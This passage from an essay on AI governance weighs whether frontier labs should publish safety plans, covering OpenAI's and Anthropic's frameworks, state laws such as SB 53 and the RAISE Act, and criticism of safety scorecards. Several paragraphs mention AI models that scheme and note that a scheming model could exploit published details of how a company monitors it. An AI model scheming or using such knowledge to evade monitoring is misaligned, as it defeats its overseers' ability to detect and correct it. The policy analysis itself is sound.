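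OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Under the framework, the advisory group was responsible for judging the safeguards either way, but outsiders could not easily find out who had done the underlying work.

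Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the delays would make much difference. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, he pointed to another internal model, which OpenAI said it had been training since 28 August, the day the large run resumed. By his reckoning, OpenAI had 10,000 copies of that model working together on a mathematical problem within days, too soon for anyone to know whether the model was aligned. If a company can train a much stronger model that quickly, he argued, a pause of a few weeks means little. OpenAI still lost time and computing power because of the delays, but it gained a chance to secure its research computers before the next large run.

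OpenAI may have more warning at its next threshold. It rated Astra's biological and chemical capabilities as High, one level below Critical, and wrote in the system card that it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches Critical. It was developing four scenarios of how an expert might use AI to create a new pathogen, had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and was drawing up a list of possible safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, the main response to a Critical model is the same in biology as in cybersecurity: OpenAI halts development until it has specified the protections the model requires. This time OpenAI could publish that specification before it has the model.

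## The case for publishing a plan, and the objections

The critics' argument depends on four claims, though they have not set them out together:

1. Models may become dangerous before the safeguards against them are ready.
2. A company will respond better to a dangerous model if it has worked out its response beforehand.
3. Publishing a plan has benefits that a private plan lacks.
4. Publishing it costs the company little.

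Some of the strongest objections come from Stein-Perlman himself and from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose ideas Stein-Perlman used in his outline of a plan.

### Whether safeguards will be ready in time

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and was not reacting to a security incident.

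Six weeks is too short for slow work such as rebuilding data centres, which weakens the optimistic argument that a company can always delay like this when it needs to, with or without a plan. Amodei called even this delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that found it needed a year would probably lose its place among the leaders.

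### Whether it helps to decide in advance

Anthropic's history gives some support to deciding early. It wrote its first policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat, and described in detail the safeguards it would need once a model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits that policy with pushing it to build increasingly accurate filters, which it switched on in May 2025. The company only had to decide early what the filters should achieve, without predicting how they would work.

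Bensinger gave a different reason in the 2022 challenge, which was that a company that writes a plan has to state its crucial assumptions in one place, so it can notice when two of them conflict or when news should change one. Stein-Perlman's doubt that Anthropic would secure its weights in time points to one such conflict, between the company's security work and its own forecast of when AI would dramatically speed up research.

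Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommend a harder exercise called scenario scrutiny, in which anyone with a proposal tries to write a detailed and plausible story where it succeeds. They think most AI policy proposals fail this test.

The main objection is that an early plan becomes outdated or ties a company to the wrong measure. Anthropic has withdrawn commitments for similar reasons. It had promised to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it developed models at the current level. It dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In a passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, Anthropic said that thresholds do not naturally come grouped in levels, so the promise added needless complexity. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

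That is a fair reason for not grouping the tests. But Anthropic could have kept a separate deadline for each threshold, and its explanation does not cover why it didn't. Stein-Perlman wrote that he found part of the explanation confusing.

One threshold in that revision shows that a precise trigger can still be a poor one. It concerned AI that speeds up AI research so much that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate by multiplying three yearly gains: 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from more efficient methods, and 3 times from improvements made after the main training. The product is about 35, so two years' progress in one year means 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. The last gain was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error. If the true average were 25, the threshold would be 625.

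Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it replaced many of its promises about future safeguards with public goals on which it grades itself. It gave several reasons:

- **Ambiguous results.** Its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which did not settle the matter. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.
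- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped to use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the higher levels of safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose. Another drawback of a strict promise is that staff have a strong reason to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if they know the company must stop once it does.

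These are good reasons for a company not to promise SL5 by itself, but weaker reasons not to plan. Anthropic had specified its earlier safeguards in detail, and it built them. It had left the later ones mostly blank because it hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. The 2022 challenge called for a plan that could branch to handle this kind of uncertainty, and Stein-Perlman asks for a playbook for the same reason. Anthropic could have written in 2023 what it would do if governments had still not acted when its models approached the higher thresholds. It would still have needed to amend the plan when something unforeseen happened.

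### What publication adds to a private plan

Only a company's own staff and advisers can criticise a private plan. If the company publishes it, outside specialists can look for mistakes, and the public can compare it with other companies' plans and with what the company later does. Bensinger hoped companies would compete to have the most sensible plan.

Amodei says this kind of competition works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and the account makes his own company look good. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

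Stein-Perlman has himself questioned how much difference better plans would make. He was happy with what he had read of a DeepMind paper on preventing misuse and misalignment, but he thought safety at DeepMind was held back less by the quality of the safety team's plans and work than by leaders' unwillingness to do "moderately costly things". He later said the same of Anthropic. If he is right, a company could publish an excellent plan by its researchers and still not carry it out.

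This is a reason to ask for the company's plan instead of the safety team's. The 2022 challenge was for each company to announce the plan as the organisation's own. Leaders who approve such a plan can say what sacrifices they will make, such as a three-month delay. If they refuse to give any figure, outsiders learn something about how willing they are. Anthropic's filters are some evidence that a public standard can also make leaders more willing to make sacrifices, but weak evidence about expensive measures, since Anthropic describes the cost of its safeguards at that level as reasonable.

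Leaders may also change their minds when they have to pay for a plan. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman warned that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost, as most of their policies allowed. Six months later, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from the more ambitious safeguards it recommended for the whole industry. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that the largest companies were weakening key commitments before governments had established a lasting alternative, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

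Publication let people notice and judge these retreats, though it did not prevent them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, and that doing so openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking them later. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research centre, also favoured honesty over commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic suffered little for the change. It still came first in the institute's July index, with a C+, which shows that a company can weaken its promises and still lead a ranking if its rivals' promises are no better.

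Greenblatt's objection concerns what companies can honestly promise. Many people in AI safety hope that companies will make "high-assurance" safety cases, meaning thorough, auditable arguments that their AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt suggests capping the total risk over a company's lifetime at 0.25%. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of making such a case. They would very likely need SL5 security, which he expects none of them to have in time, and they would have to rule out scheming. Even very favourable evidence might only lower his estimate of the probability of scheming to around 3%, twelve times the limit.

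He doesn't expect companies to stop if they cannot make a high-assurance safety case. A pause might have to last many years, and a company that paused alone would fall far behind. He also thinks that a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it can use its models to reduce the danger from other companies' AI. On this view, a company that publishes a promise to make such a case gives the public false comfort.

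But Greenblatt also gives companies a reason to publish what they would really do. He points out that a company intending to pause could explain its policy clearly to the public or its employees and ask the employees to hold it to that policy. None had done so, which he took as some evidence that none would pause. Suppose a company wrote, "If we cannot show that the risk is below 1%, we will continue and publish our estimate." Many readers would be alarmed, but governments and employees would know what to expect.

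### What the state laws require

The law can require companies to publish even if they aren't convinced it is worthwhile. California's SB 53 already makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The act also requires transparency reports, protects whistleblowers, and sets up a way to report serious safety incidents, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation.

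New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to make required reports or make false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to the firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

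The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But both states leave each company to decide, in its own framework, which safeguards a model needs at a given threshold.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose a company promises 300 hours of attacks on its safeguards before each release and manages only 250. It has broken its framework, while a rival that promised "appropriate testing" could do 50 hours and argue that it had complied. The fine is a small part of the incentive, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company may care more about avoiding a public finding that it broke the law.

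It is hard to tell whether companies have become vaguer for this reason. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, but it may have had other reasons. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Separate documents could let a company keep ambitious goals in its voluntary policy and put only safer promises in the one regulators enforce. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of vagueness by requiring every framework to include measurable tests, or by having independent auditors judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

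### What publication costs

A full plan might reveal how a company expects to build more capable AI, which would help its rivals. It might also help attackers, because some safeguards work better when their details are secret. A scheming model could exploit a detailed description of how the company monitors it.

Other ideas are safe to publish but sound strange when explained briefly, a problem acknowledged in the 2022 challenge. Companies already face criticism for talking about extreme risks. Amodei says Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators.

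The critics answer that companies can leave out the sensitive parts. Anthropic already does something like this with the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It may remove material to obey the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. But a company can also remove whatever embarrasses it. Anthropic's policy addresses this by having outside experts, in certain circumstances, read a version with few or no omissions and comment publicly on the report's reasoning. When Anthropic announced the policy in February 2026, its models did not yet require such a review, though the company was running trials.

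A company risks losing to less careful rivals mostly by carrying out a plan, rather than by publishing it, and can limit that risk by making some promises conditional. Stein-Perlman suggested that companies promise to adopt very strong security, despite the cost, if all the other developers are willing to do the same. A company gives up little by making that offer publicly, and its rivals need to know about the offer before they can accept it.

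### Governments instead of company plans

Some people who share the critics' fears, including researchers at MIRI, where the 2022 challenge began, think that no company's plan could be good enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared four ways of handling advanced AI. It called the one closest to the present, in which governments leave companies largely alone, "extremely unsafe". It also rejected a race led by the US government and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The team wants governments to build the technical and legal means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, which it calls an "Off Switch", and eventually to use them for an international halt that could last decades. It concedes that this would be difficult and is not a complete strategy.

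Larsen, Greenblatt and colleagues write in *AI 2040* that the industry has "no remotely adequate plan" for controlling AI much smarter than people. They add that if a company did control it, a tiny group would gain enormous power. In the scenario they recommend, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, companies do all their AI research in the open, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

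Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants governments to help set the pace. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and include a way to slow the most advanced development. As a first step, according to Lotz, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. This is more concrete than most company promises, although Anthropic presumably decides which models count.

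In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He thinks society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

Governments that took charge would still need plans from the companies, because officials cannot stop dangerous work safely unless they know where it is happening and how each company will shut it down. A more serious worry is that voluntary plans could persuade politicians that legislation is unnecessary. So far, California and New York have instead turned a voluntary practice into law, and Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform early AI rules. But these laws mostly require companies to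 disclose what they do, which is far less than MIRI or Amodei wants.

### Criticism of the scorecards

Stein-Perlman's scorecards were meant to make companies easier to compare, but some readers thought he was measuring the wrong things. When he launched the first one in 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, objected that it focused too heavily on AI escaping human control. Hendrycks also thought Stein-Perlman gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break, and scored young companies too generously on security compared with large technology firms that have protected valuable systems for years. He would have given points for how companies treated proposed laws. His centre had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, which some companies opposed much more strongly than others. Stein-Perlman welcomed the criticism but disputed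 some of the facts.

Another reader, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, thought the scorecard was unfair to companies that had a credible plan to add a safeguard once their models became powerful enough to need it. Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. But someone else said it would be awkward if companies could earn points just by saying they would do something, and wanted them to demonstrate their security. A scorer could avoid both problems by giving credit for a plan only when outsiders can check the company's progress, for example by inspecting building work at a data centre.

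The second scorecard, in 2025, drew complaints about its percentages in the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, questioned how many it used. Anders Lindström called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100% or 37% would mean. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, replied that the numbers were a way to sort a huge amount of prose into categories and show readers where the companies differed most.

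Lindström's question is a good one. The scorecard's percentage measures how much a company has done of what Stein-Perlman thinks it should do, but readers could mistake it for a measure of how safe the company is. A company could score 100% and still cause a catastrophe if he had left something important off his list.
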